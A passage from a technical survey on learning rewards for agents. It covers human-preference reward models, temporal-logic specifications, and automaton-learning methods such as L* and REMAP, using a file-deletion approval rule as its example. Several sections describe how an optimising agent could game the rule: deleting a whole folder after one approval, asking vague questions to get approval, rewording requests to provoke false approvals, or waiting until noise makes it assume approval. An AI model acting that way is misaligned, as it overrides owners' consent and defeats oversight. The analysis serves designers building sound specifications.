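| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training runs approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, rather than minimising its distance to the mouth. Both rules reward the same movement while the spoon is in front of the face, but the agent kept going and moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot arm folded up and spun because speed was weakly correlated with success in the data.

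Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, where the spoon's position is relevant but the model used it wrongly. Removing relevant inputs can sharply reduce success. In one version of the feeding task, the success rate was 97% when the reward model's inputs included the food's position and 4% when they didn't. In the latter case, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

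The scratching task is closest to the deletion rule, because the true reward requires each contact to be some distance from the previous one. The reward model received both the current and previous positions but still didn't learn this requirement. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input that showed whether the robot had just completed a scratch. This input works like a labelling function, so one remedy for a reward model that fails in this way is to give it part of a formal specification.

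Another remedy is to ask people for reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) represent each run as a vector φ and use a language model to turn the stated reason into a vector ψ. They split φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

φ = φ₁ + φ₂, where φ₁ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ.

Training pushes the reward model to account for the preference using only φ₁, the part related to the stated reason, and to give both runs the same score for φ₂, the rest. If the reason is "the cube is larger", a difference in colour should end up in φ₂ and stop affecting the comparison.

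They tested this with a simulated robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. These are the shares of swapped pairs that each reward model ranked correctly:

| Training method | With state inputs | With images |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54% | 17% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 60% | 17% |
| Two tasks, reasons as an extra training signal | 62% | 29% |
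| Two tasks, reasons with the split above | 82% | 71% |

A score of 17% is much worse than guessing, which suggests that the image model had learned to prefer red. Reasons helped only a little without the split, but with the split, accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. With state inputs and four training tasks, however, the method did slightly worse than the model without reasons at judging which cube to pull.

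A program generated all the preferences and reasons, so the results don't show how well the method handles vague or mistaken explanations. The method also computes φ by summing one vector per step. For the deletion rule, "a, d" (approval, then deletion) and "d, a" would therefore have the same φ unless the state already recorded the approval.

### When the labels are wrong

An automaton reads only the events its designer chose, so it can't pick up an accidental feature such as the time of day. But it depends entirely on the labelling function to identify those events correctly.

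Suppose the labelling function misses an approval and reports o instead. The deletion automaton stays in "no live approval", although the owner has agreed. If the agent deletes nothing in the meantime, the next approval corrects the state:

| Real event | Reported event | Correct state | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | o | Live approval | No live approval |
| o | o | Live approval | No live approval |
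| a | a | Live approval | Live approval |
| d | d | No live approval | No live approval |

If the agent uses the missed approval, the error becomes permanent. With a reward of +1 for an approved deletion and −10 for the first unapproved one, this happens:

| Real event | Reported event | Correct state | Correct reward | Automaton's state | Reward given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | o | Live approval | 0 | No live approval | 0 |
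| d | d | No live approval | +1 | Rule broken | −10 |
| a | a | Live approval | 0 | Rule broken | 0 |
| d | d | No live approval | +1 | Rule broken | 0 |

One wrong label turns a total of 2 into −10. If a run contains 20 deletions with one approval each, a detector that catches 95% of approvals has a 64% chance of missing at least one, so most faultless runs like this would count as violations. Dropping the "rule broken" state and penalizing each unapproved deletion separately limits the effect of such errors. A missed approval then causes one wrong penalty, and the automaton returns to the correct state after that deletion.

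A false report of approval is worse for the owner. The automaton moves to "live approval", rewards the next deletion and returns to "no live approval", with no sign of an error.

Parać and colleagues address both kinds of error by keeping probabilities for the automaton's states. After each step, the program considers every set of events that might have occurred, follows the automaton's transition for each, and adds up the probabilities that lead to the same state. With the earlier detector, only about 16% of reported approvals are real, because approvals occur on just 1% of steps. Two reports raise the probability of a live approval to about 30%. With the rewards above, deleting immediately is worth the risk only if that probability is above 91%, which would take about 14 reports, so a better detector would be more practical.

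The method is less useful for missed approvals. When this detector reports nothing, the chance that it has just missed an approval is only 0.05%, so the agent remains almost certain that it has no permission.

Parać and colleagues tested their method on errands in a grid-world office, where agents had to learn the reward machine from noisy labels. These agents often did as well as agents given a handwritten machine, except on the noisiest version of a coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of a task with four stops. When all the sensors were noisy, the method worked reliably as long as detections were at least about 75% likely to be right. At 50%, training didn't finish within 24 hours.

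A simpler approach is to accept every label whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold. When detections were 80% likely to be right, a threshold of 70% worked well but 90% made learning impossible, so the designer must know roughly how noisy the sensors are. Parać and colleagues also assume that the agent always learns for certain whether it completed the task. For the deletion rule, someone would have to determine after each run whether every deletion had an approval, which the detector was supposed to do.

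Label errors are easier to investigate than reward confusion because a designer can estimate their rate by checking a sample of emails. A designer would test whether a reward model depends on office hours only if they already suspected it.

### What the comparisons and formulas leave out

A reward model has no direct evidence about behaviour that never appears in its comparisons. Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows a second deletion after a single approval. A set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 clips, so there is an 82% chance that none of them shows it.

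More comparisons help only if they show different behaviour. The 52,326 comparisons that Tien and colleagues used for each task were all the possible pairs of just 324 runs. They also trained reward models on smaller sets, with these success rates:

| Task | 780 comparisons (40 runs) | 7,140 comparisons (120 runs) | 52,326 comparisons (324 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4% | 5% | 10% |
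| Feeding a patient | 6% | 44% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1% |

Using 67 times as many comparisons made a large difference to feeding but almost none to scratching. Hwang and colleagues similarly found that, in the cube task, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons barely helped the methods that didn't use the split, because the larger cube was still always red. With the split, doubling the comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 raised accuracy on swapped colours from 82% to 91%.

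For the deletion rule, a designer could generate clips with two deletions after one approval and ask people to compare them with acceptable runs. This takes little effort, but the designer has to think of the case first, and someone who can list all such cases could probably write the rule.

A formula covers every sequence, however rare, but an agent may be able to satisfy it trivially. The deletion rule says what must be true *if* the agent deletes something, so an agent that never deletes anything keeps it perfectly. Adding requirements tends to move the problem:

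- With F d, there must be at least one deletion. The agent can delete one temporary file and stop.
- With G(a → F d), every approval must lead to a deletion. The agent can avoid asking for approval.
- With GF a, approvals must never stop coming. The agent now has to pester the owner, and an owner who refuses makes the goal impossible.

At this point it is simpler to reward useful deletions and keep the formula as a limit on how the agent earns the reward. A monitor can also count how often the agent deletes something, which is the condition before the formula's arrow. An agent that deletes nothing in 1,000 runs never violates the formula, but this is no evidence that it respects approvals.

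People probably leave out something important more often when the task is larger. Rani and colleagues expected participants to specify too little, but they more often specified too much. In the main study, 36% of the reward specifications were correct but longer than necessary, and only 9% were correct but also allowed other optimal behaviour. Each task had only six or seven facts, so people could go through the whole list, which nobody can do for a company's storage system.

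### What optimisation does to errors

An agent that searches for a high score tends to find behaviour that the reward model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and the model's scores for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then too high by about 3.2 on average. With a million behaviours, it is too high by about 4.9, even though the model is just as accurate on a typical behaviour.

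The robot tasks show the same effect with trained networks. In the feeding task, the agent trained on the learned reward averaged 277 under that reward but −27 under the true reward. An agent trained on the true reward averaged 124 under the learned reward and 129 under the true one. The first agent succeeded at maximising the reward it was given, but that reward was wrong, which illustrates the gap between reward error and regret.

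Accuracy on the original data can even point in the wrong direction. Tien and colleagues compared a reward model trained on perfect answers with one trained on answers from a simulated reviewer who sometimes chose the worse run. They measured how far each model was from the true reward, where a lower number is better:

| Answers used in training | Distance on the training runs | Distance on the agent's later behaviour |
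|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The noisy model looked better until an agent optimised it. When Tien and colleagues added the usual penalty for moving away from the behaviour in the data, performance worsened because the agent also learned to exploit the network that measured that distance. They think other versions of the penalty could still work.

The reasons that Hwang and colleagues collected gave better results. On a new task for which the reward model had seen no comparisons, agents that used Hwang and colleagues' rewards succeeded up to twice as often as agents that used other learned rewards. However, these agents learned from a fixed set of recorded runs, which limits how far they can stray, so an agent that can try anything would be a harder test.

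A formula means the same thing on every sequence, so it has no hidden errors of this kind. The rewards that a program derives from it can still be wrong, as with the faulty translation from 2014. The usual problem is that the agent satisfies the specification in a way its writer didn't intend. If *d* stands for a delete command, the agent can remove a whole folder with one command after one approval. If any click on "approve" counts as *a*, the agent can ask "Continue with maintenance?" without mentioning what it will delete. The automaton stays in an accepting state in both cases.

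Optimisation also makes label errors more dangerous. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 1% of the owner's replies as approvals. If the agent can ask 100 times in different words, and the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one false approval. The detector's error rate on ordinary emails may therefore be much lower than its error rate on the replies the agent learns to provoke.

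Even a noise-tolerant reward machine can be exploited. With the detector described earlier, every quiet step adds a 0.05% chance that the owner has given an approval that the detector missed. After about 4,500 quiet steps, the probability of a live approval passes 91%, and the agent can expect to gain by deleting something even though the detector has never reported an approval. The deletion is reasonable if owners approve something on 1% of steps, but if they approve only when asked, the agent has become confident that it has approval merely by waiting.

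Once someone notices a loophole in a specification, they can usually name it and close it, for example by counting deleted files instead of delete commands. Correcting a reward model takes new comparisons and retraining, which can also change its scores for unrelated behaviour. Each clause added to a specification, though, makes it longer and possibly harder to check. Siu and colleagues found only a slight, statistically insignificant trend towards more mistakes on complex specifications, but their longest specification had just 49 symbols.

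## Learning an automaton directly from comparisons

A reward model trained on comparisons may learn the right rule, but a designer can't read that rule from the network's weights. A program can instead use people's comparisons to search for a finite automaton, which a designer can read, edit and verify but doesn't have to write. Several methods for doing this adapt a 1987 algorithm that used answers about single sequences rather than pairs.

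### Angluin's L* algorithm

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, introduced L*, in which a program called the learner identifies an unknown automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question:

- **Membership query:** is this sequence acceptable?
- **Equivalence query:** is this automaton right? If it isn't, the teacher gives a counterexample, which is a sequence that the automaton misjudges.

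The teacher can be a person or a program, including a trained neural network.

The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row represents the beginning of a run, each column represents a continuation, and each cell contains the verdict on the run they form. If two beginnings have identical rows, the learner treats them as leading to the same state, because no continuation it has tried distinguishes them.

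For the deletion rule, the learner starts with the empty sequence as its only known state. It asks about that sequence and about each single event:

| Beginning | Acceptable? |
|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes |
| a | Yes |
| d | No |
| o | Yes |

The row for "d" doesn't match the row of any known state, so the table isn't *closed*. The learner adds "d" to the known states and queries "d, a", "d, d" and "d, o", which are all unacceptable. Every event from a known state now leads to a known state, so the table is closed. It describes a two-state automaton that forbids all deletions.

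The learner submits this automaton in an equivalence query, and the teacher replies with the counterexample "a, d". The learner adds "a" and "a, d" to its list of beginnings. At this point the empty sequence and "a" have the same row, but adding d to the first gives an unacceptable sequence and adding d to the second gives an acceptable one. The table isn't *consistent*, because two beginnings that look like the same state behave differently after the same event. The learner repairs this by adding a column for the continuation d:

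| Beginning | Acceptable as it stands? | Acceptable after one more d? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No | No live approval |
| a | Yes | Yes | Live approval |
| d | No | No | Rule broken |
| a, d | Yes | No | No live approval |

The new column shows whether the agent could delete something next, which is what having a live approval means. The table also contains nine beginnings that are one event longer than these, and each matches one of the same three patterns. The table is therefore closed and consistent, and it gives the correct three-state automaton, which the teacher accepts.

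This run takes 22 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

### Replacing verdicts with comparisons

Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, adapted L* to a teacher who compares sequences instead of judging them one at a time. Their algorithm, REMAP, uses preference queries, in which the learner asks which of two sequences is better, or whether they are equally good. REMAP puts a variable in each cell of the table, where L* would put a value, because a comparison doesn't give the value of either sequence. It also records what the comparisons reveal about the variables.

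These are its first steps on the deletion rule, with 1 for acceptable sequences and 0 for unacceptable ones:

1. The learner creates a variable for each of the empty sequence, "a", "d" and "o". Comparisons with the empty sequence show that "a" and "o" are equally good and "d" is worse.
2. It replaces variables that must be equal with a single one, a step called unification. The empty sequence, "a" and "o" now share the variable v₁, and "d" has v₂, with v₁ > v₂.
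3. The row for "d" is new, so the table isn't closed. The learner adds "d, a", "d, d" and "d, o", and comparisons show that all three are as bad as "d". They get v₂ as well.
4. The table is now closed and consistent. It describes a two-state automaton whose outputs are still the unknowns v₁ and v₂.
5. A constraint solver looks for values that fit. The only possible outputs are 0 and 1, so v₁ must be 1 and v₂ must be 0.
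6. The learner submits this automaton, which forbids all deletions. The teacher returns the counterexample "a, d" and reveals that its true value is 1.

From here the run continues as in L*. Comparisons show that "a, d" is as good as the empty sequence, the table becomes inconsistent, and adding a column for d separates "live approval" from "no live approval". REMAP can do this because closedness and consistency depend only on which cells are equal, and comparisons can show that without giving the cells' values.

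### How many questions REMAP needs

Each counterexample shows that the proposed automaton has too few states or that the solver chose a wrong or incomplete set of values. Hsiung and colleagues prove that every round adds a state or settles the value of one output. If the correct automaton has n states and there are k possible outputs, REMAP makes at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries. The deletion rule has three states and two possible outputs, so the maximum is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 queries.

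The number of comparisons depends on the size of the table. If counterexamples have at most m events and there are e kinds of event, the table contains at most

(n + m(n + k − 1)) · (1 + e) · n

sequences. The first factor counts the beginnings that the learner adds to close the table or to include a counterexample. The second adds every one-event extension, and the third is the maximum number of columns. With n = 3, k = 2, e = 3 and counterexamples of up to three events, the limit is 15 × 4 × 3 = 180 sequences. The run above needs only 22, because one short counterexample is enough.

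REMAP puts the sequences in order with a standard sorting method, so the number of comparisons grows slightly faster than the number of sequences. The bound is O(mn² ln(mn²)) if the numbers of events and outputs are fixed. In their experiments, a table with N sequences took about 0.2114 · N ln N comparisons, which comes to 198 for 180 sequences. L* would ask 180 membership queries for the same table. At four seconds each, 198 comparisons would take 13 minutes. (The fitted curve isn't reliable for very small tables. For 22 sequences it gives 14, but sorting 22 items takes at least 21 comparisons.)

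REMAP was tested on 14 gridworld tasks whose reward machines were known. Four were office errands, such as delivering coffee and mail or patrolling rooms. The other ten came from a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where an agent must collect materials and make tools in a certain order while avoiding hazards. REMAP ran 100 times on each task, and with exact equivalence queries it always found the correct reward machine.

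In a second version, the teacher checked each proposed machine on a random sample of sequences instead of comparing it with the true one. The learner then sometimes stopped with a wrong machine. As the samples grew, the share of correct machines rose to 100%, and agents trained on the learned machines did as well as agents trained on the true ones.

### What the teacher has to know

The teacher in all these experiments was a program that had the correct automaton and never made a mistake. A person would find several parts of the teacher's job difficult.

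The program answered exact equivalence queries by comparing the proposed automaton with the target, but anyone who already has the target doesn't need to learn it. A person could instead read the proposed automaton and judge whether it is right, but people tend to approve specifications that allow bad behaviour.

Random sampling avoids this problem but brings back the need to judge single sequences, which REMAP was supposed to replace. For 95% confidence that the learned automaton misjudges at most 1% of sequences, the theorem requires 369 samples for the first equivalence query and 577 for the fourth, or about 1,900 in all. Someone has to know the right verdict on each sample, and there are ten times as many samples as verdicts L* needs to fill the largest possible table.

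The true value that comes with each counterexample matters more for a reward machine than for the deletion rule. Under the deletion rule, once the learner has seen one acceptable and one unacceptable sequence, their order determines the value of each. With a reward machine, the order of two rewards doesn't show whether the penalty for a violation is 1 or 10.

REMAP also relies on exact ties. A manager who likes to see work done may prefer "a, d" to "o, o", although both follow the rule. If the manager reports this preference, the learner has to treat the two sequences as different outputs, and it will run out of outputs or learn a different rule. A mistaken tie is worse, because if a reviewer misses one violation and calls a good and a bad sequence equal, unification merges everything known to equal the good sequence with everything known to equal the bad one.

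Such mistakes are likely. Even if a reviewer has only an independent 1% chance of getting each comparison wrong, the chance of 200 correct answers in a row is 13%. Hsiung and colleagues leave the handling of inconsistent answers to future work.

### Comparing totals instead of last steps

When REMAP learns a reward machine, the value of a sequence is the reward for its last event. With +1 for an approved deletion and −10 for the first unapproved one, the sequences "a, d, o" and "d, o" both end with a reward of 0, so the teacher must call them equal, although only the second breaks the rule. A person comparing whole runs would not judge them equal.

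*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) addresses this with an algorithm called QUINTIC. It learns quantitative automata, which have a number on each state and a formula that combines the numbers along a run. The formula can be a sum, a discounted sum, a product or the last value, and the learner knows in advance which one the teacher uses. "Modulo theories" means a solver reasons about the automaton together with a theory of arithmetic.

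Totals make learning harder because comparisons no longer show which cells are equal. Suppose the learner wants to know whether the second deletion in "a, d, a, d" earns as much as the first. The relevant comparisons give these answers:

- "a, d" is better than "a".
- "a, d, a, d" is better than "a, d, a".
- "a, d, a" is better than "a".
- "a, d, a, d" is better than "a, d".

All four answers fit a reward of 1 for each deletion. They also fit 1 for the first and 2 for the second, so the learner can't tell whether the two deletions lead to the same state.

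QUINTIC guesses that as many cells as possible are equal, which tends to keep the automaton small, and builds an automaton from that guess. If counterexamples rule the automaton out, it goes back and tries another guess. QUINTIC also limits the number of successive guesses, and raises the limit only when every option within it has failed, so that the search can't follow one bad sequence of guesses forever. The proof that QUINTIC finds a smallest correct automaton depends on this limit. Without the limit, the search never finished for some targets that used products.

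QUINTIC learned all 25 of its test automata under each of the four formulas, again from a simulated teacher. Discounted sums and products were generally the hardest. Some problems involved more than 1,000 pairs of cells that might or might not be equal. Giving the learner the true value of each counterexample, rather than only marking its prediction wrong, tended to reduce the solver's running time but did not always reduce the number of guesses.

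### Mixing verdicts and comparisons

A learner can also ask both membership queries and comparisons. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) argues that people are relatively bad at answering membership queries and make fewer mistakes with comparisons, although each comparison contains less information.

The only assumption is that people never prefer an unacceptable sequence to an acceptable one. The manager may therefore prefer "a, d" to "o, o" without causing errors in learning, and may also say that two sequences can't be compared. However, each preference provides little information. If someone prefers "a, d" to "d, a", both could be acceptable, both could be unacceptable, or only "a, d" could be acceptable. The answer excludes only automata that accept "d, a" and reject "a, d".

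Comparisons alone cannot identify the automaton under this assumption, because an automaton that accepts every sequence fits any set of preferences, and so does one that rejects every sequence. The learner also needs some sequences labeled as accepted or rejected.

The algorithm uses a solver for logical formulas to search for small automata that fit all the answers so far. It picks two that disagree and looks for the membership query and the comparison that would rule out the most candidates. Then it chooses between the two questions based on their designer-set costs and how useful each kind has been so far.

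In the main experiment, a robot had to learn that after stepping in water it must visit a dryer before it recharges. L* needed 11 membership queries for this task. The mixed method could use fewer, but required more queries in total. As membership queries became more burdensome, it replaced each one with about two comparisons on average.

The exchange rate varied much more on the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven small automata. These are the averages for three of them when a membership query cost eight times as much as a comparison:

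| Language | Membership queries without comparisons | Membership queries with comparisons | Comparisons | Comparisons per membership query saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 12.1 |

The mixture saves time on language 5 even if a verdict takes only twice as long as a comparison, but on language 7 it saves time only if a verdict takes more than 12 times as long. Language 4 forbids more than two 0s in a row, and its automaton has four states. When Shah and colleagues extended the automaton to six states, the algorithm needed 23.6 membership queries and 218.6 comparisons.

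Unlike REMAP, this method can recover from some wrong answers. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or prefers a sequence they called unacceptable to one they called acceptable, the solver finds a set of answers that can't all be true. The learner drops those answers and asks more questions. It can't detect mistakes that are consistent with the other answers, as can happen when a reviewer always overlooks early approvals. The experiments used simulated answers with random errors.

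### Automata with incomparable outcomes

All the automata so far give each sequence a verdict or a number. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) studies preference automata, where each state has a rank and some ranks are incomparable. To compare two sequences, a program runs the automaton on each and compares the ranks of the states where the two runs end. One sequence may be better, the two may be equally good, or they may be incomparable.

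Their main example is a robot bee that pollinates a garden of tulips, daisies and orchids. The owner's preferences have four ranks:

- The best outcome is to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other type of flower.
- Two outcomes come next, and the owner can't compare them: pollinating two types starting with daisies or orchids, and pollinating only tulips.
- The worst outcome is to pollinate nothing, or only daisies or only orchids.

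The learner gets a fixed set of comparisons and can't ask for more. This makes the problem much harder than it is for L*, which chooses its own sequences. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether some preference automaton with at most k states fits the data is NP-complete. Checking a proposed automaton against the data is quick, but no known method efficiently finds a smallest one in every case. The problem is already hard when each sequence is simply good or bad, so the difficulty doesn't come from incomparable outcomes.

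The algorithm merges states instead of searching for the smallest automaton. It first groups sequences that are tied, directly or through a chain of ties, and ranks the groups. It then builds a tree with a state for each prefix of the sequences, and tries to merge each state with an earlier one. When two states merge, the states they lead to after the same event must also merge. If this would give one state two different ranks, the algorithm rejects the original merge.

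Suppose comparisons have shown that the empty sequence, "a" and "a, d" are equally good, and that "d" and "a, d, d" are equally bad:

| Merge tried | What else would have to merge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "a" with the empty sequence | "a, d" (good) with "d" (bad) | Rejected |
| "d" with the empty sequence or "a" | A bad state with a good one | Rejected |
| "a, d" with the empty sequence | "a, d, d" (bad) with "d" (bad) | Accepted |

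The first rejection creates the state "live approval", and the accepted merge shows that a deletion uses up the approval. Five sequences are therefore enough to find the three states, but not all the transitions between them.

The algorithm is guaranteed to find the right automaton if the data form a *characteristic sample*. The sequences in such a sample cover every state and transition, and they include continuations that distinguish each pair of states the algorithm might wrongly merge. The comparisons must also determine how every two sequences in the sample relate. Given such a sample, the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Checking whether a sample is characteristic requires knowing the right automaton, so a user can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

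For the garden, Rahmani and Fu generated ten random samples of each size and compared every sequence with either a third or a half of the others. These are the numbers of samples, out of ten, that led to the right automaton:

| Sequences | Each compared with a third | Each compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 9 |
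| 600 | 8 | 9 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

With 200 sequences, comparing each with half the others takes 10,000 comparisons if every pair counts once, or 20,000 if each sequence gets its own list of 100. At four seconds per comparison, a person would need 11 to 22 hours. Comparing each sequence with a third of the others takes about 6,700 or 13,300 comparisons, depending on the same choice. A program supplied all the answers instead of a person.

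Adding sequences didn't always help. Among samples of 300 or more sequences with the smaller share of comparisons, those that weren't characteristic fell short only because the comparisons didn't determine how all the sequences were related. The algorithm treats two groups as incomparable unless the data imply an order, so a missing comparison can look the same as a person's judgment that neither outcome is better.

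Most of the 10,000 comparisons are probably unnecessary. If the learner had one example of each of the four ranks, it could compare every sequence with those examples, using at most 800 comparisons. If the answers were consistent, this would reveal as much as comparing all 19,900 pairs. Rahmani and Fu leave this kind of active questioning to future work.

### Teaching a robot with demonstrations and verdicts

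Programs gave all the answers in the experiments described so far. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) tested their method with people in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, but that method uses demonstrations and yes-or-no verdicts instead of comparisons.

The robot assigns probabilities to LTL formulas that combine three kinds of clause: something must never happen, something must eventually happen, or one thing must not happen before another. These clauses can require an approval before the first deletion, but not a new approval before each later one.

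A person first demonstrates the task twice. Many formulas fit both demonstrations, and the robot favours the stricter ones because a demonstration is less likely to satisfy many clauses by chance. Each additional satisfied clause doubles a formula's weight. If people always put the plate down before the bowl, the robot gives more weight to formulas that require that order.

The robot then looks for a way of doing the task whose chance of being acceptable it estimates to be as close as possible to 50%, carries it out, and asks the person whether it was acceptable. For example, it might place the bowl without the plate. If the person accepts this, formulas requiring the plate to be placed first become much less likely.

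In simulations, this method recovered the intended formula better than learning from the same number of demonstrations without questions. With demonstrations alone, the robot could become confident in a formula that was too strict, because repeated correct examples never show which of their features are optional.

In the study with people, 27 participants used two demonstrations and three verdicts to teach a robot arm to set a dinner table. In the first task, the dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to be placed in that order, and the knife and fork could be placed at any time. In the second, the dinner plate had to come before the bowl, the cutlery was optional and the small plate was forbidden.

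| | Participants | Right formula ranked first | Top formula wrong by one clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 21 | 14 | 4 |
| Second task | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Afterwards, the robot set the table three times for each person and never made a mistake. But for 11 of the 27 participants, the formula it rated most likely was wrong. A robot that follows an unnecessarily strict formula still sets the table correctly, so its owner would notice the error only when the robot would not do something harmless.

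## Extracting an automaton from a trained reward model

People tire of answering a learner's questions, but a trained reward model can score any number of sequences. Once a neural network has been trained on people's comparisons, a program can query the network instead of the people and build an automaton that behaves like it. A designer can then read the automaton or compare it with a written rule.

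Nobody appears to have published an automaton extracted from a reward model trained on people's comparisons. In the nearest work, Hsiung and colleagues learn a reward machine from comparisons without training a network, and *RLAF* uses an automaton to generate the comparisons that train a reward model. *RLAF*'s setup would suit a first test of extraction, because the right automaton is known in advance. Researchers have mostly extracted automata from networks that learned formal languages from exact labels, which is probably an easier case.

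### Grouping the network's hidden states

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, observed that a recurrent network's hidden states, which are lists of numbers, tend to form clusters after training, and supposed that each cluster plays the part of one automaton state. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. With N units, this cuts the space of hidden states into q^N boxes.
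2. Start from the network's initial hidden state, feed in each possible event, and note which box the new hidden state falls into.
3. Make each newly reached box a state of the automaton. Use the first hidden state that landed there to find out where further events lead.
4. Stop when no event leads to a new box, then merge states that behave identically.

Eight units with three intervals each give 6,561 boxes, but the search visits only the boxes that it reaches from the initial state.

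Different values of q can give different automata. To see which to trust, Omlin and Giles trained networks on strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton, with 25 networks for each size of training set. They extracted automata with q from 2 to 10 and kept those that classified every training string correctly. These are the average error rates on test strings:

| Training strings | Length of test strings | Network | Smallest automaton | Other automata |
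|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Up to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | Up to 15 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |

The smallest automaton was much more accurate than the network it came from. The network's hidden states become less stable as a string gets longer, while an automaton's states remain stable at any length. Omlin and Giles therefore recommend starting with q = 2 and stopping at the first automaton that fits the training data. With only 100 training strings, even the smallest automaton was wrong 37% of the time, because extraction can't supply information that the training data lacked.

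The LSTM reward models of Early and colleagues look well suited to this method, because each hidden state had only two numbers and the states already formed separate groups. The method is harder to apply to larger networks, since even q = 2 gives 2⁶⁴ boxes for 64 hidden units.

### Using the network as the teacher

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extract an automaton without fixing the boxes in advance. They run L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from membership and equivalence queries, with the network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy to answer because the program only has to feed the sequence to the network and check whether the network accepts it.

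Equivalence queries are harder, since no program can try infinitely many sequences. Weiss and colleagues approximate them with a second, rougher automaton, which they get by dividing the hidden states into regions. At first there is only one region. The program explores this automaton and the one from L* side by side, and looks for two kinds of conflict:

- The network and the L* automaton give different verdicts on a sequence. The program returns this sequence to L* as a counterexample.
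- One region matches two different L* states. The program finds a continuation that should separate those states and runs the resulting sequences through the network. If the L* automaton is wrong about one of them, that sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so the program splits it.

The query succeeds when no conflicts remain. Every counterexample is a real difference between L*'s automaton and the network, so L* adds only states that the network's behaviour justifies. But the two automata can match each other while both differ from the network.

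The researchers tested the method on networks that had learned nine random ten-state automata. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and on average they agreed with their networks on 99.9% of sequences of 1,000 symbols. Each extraction took at most 30 seconds. On the same networks, the method of Omlin and Giles hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

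Extraction also exposed mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction program found strings with no @ sign that the network accepted, while random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds. The program never found a good automaton for this network. Its last complete automaton had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

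### An approval that lasts forever

Suppose people have compared only runs with at most one deletion. The rules "each deletion needs an approval given since the last deletion" and "one approval covers all later deletions" are equivalent on these runs, so a reward model can learn the second rule and still get every held-out comparison right.

Suppose the model gives a total of about 0 to runs that it treats as acceptable and about −3 to the rest. A program can turn these scores into verdicts by accepting every run that scores above −1.5. L* then begins just as it would with the right rule. It proposes an automaton that forbids all deletions, receives the counterexample "a, d", and adds a column for one more deletion:

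| Beginning | Acceptable as it stands? | Acceptable after one more d? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No | Never approved |
| a | Yes | Yes | Approved |
| d | No | No | Rule broken |
| a, d | Yes | **Yes** | Approved |

Under the written rule, the answer in bold would be "No". Because the reward model accepts "a, d, d", the rows for "a, d" and "a" match, and L* treats them as the same state. This is the extracted automaton:

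| State | after a | after d | after o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never approved | Approved | Rule broken | Never approved |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

The extracted automaton has three states, like the automaton for the written rule, so its size doesn't reveal the error. A program that compares the two automata finds that the shortest sequence on which they disagree is "a, d, d". Of the 59,049 possible sequences of ten events, they disagree on 18,579, or 31%. Held-out comparisons miss the error only because they come from the same kind of runs as the training data.

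The designer can now ask a person to compare "a, d, d" with "a, d, o". If the person objects to the second deletion, the reward model is wrong. If they think it was fine, the written rule may need changing.

One new comparison will hardly affect a network trained on thousands. But the designer can use the two automata to generate as many disagreements as needed, for example by adding different numbers of o's between the events. After retraining, the designer has to extract an automaton again, because the new network may have new faults.

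If nobody has written the rule down, there is no second automaton to compare with the extracted one. The designer then has to read the table and notice that a deletion leaves "Approved" unchanged, which is manageable with three states but not with three hundred.

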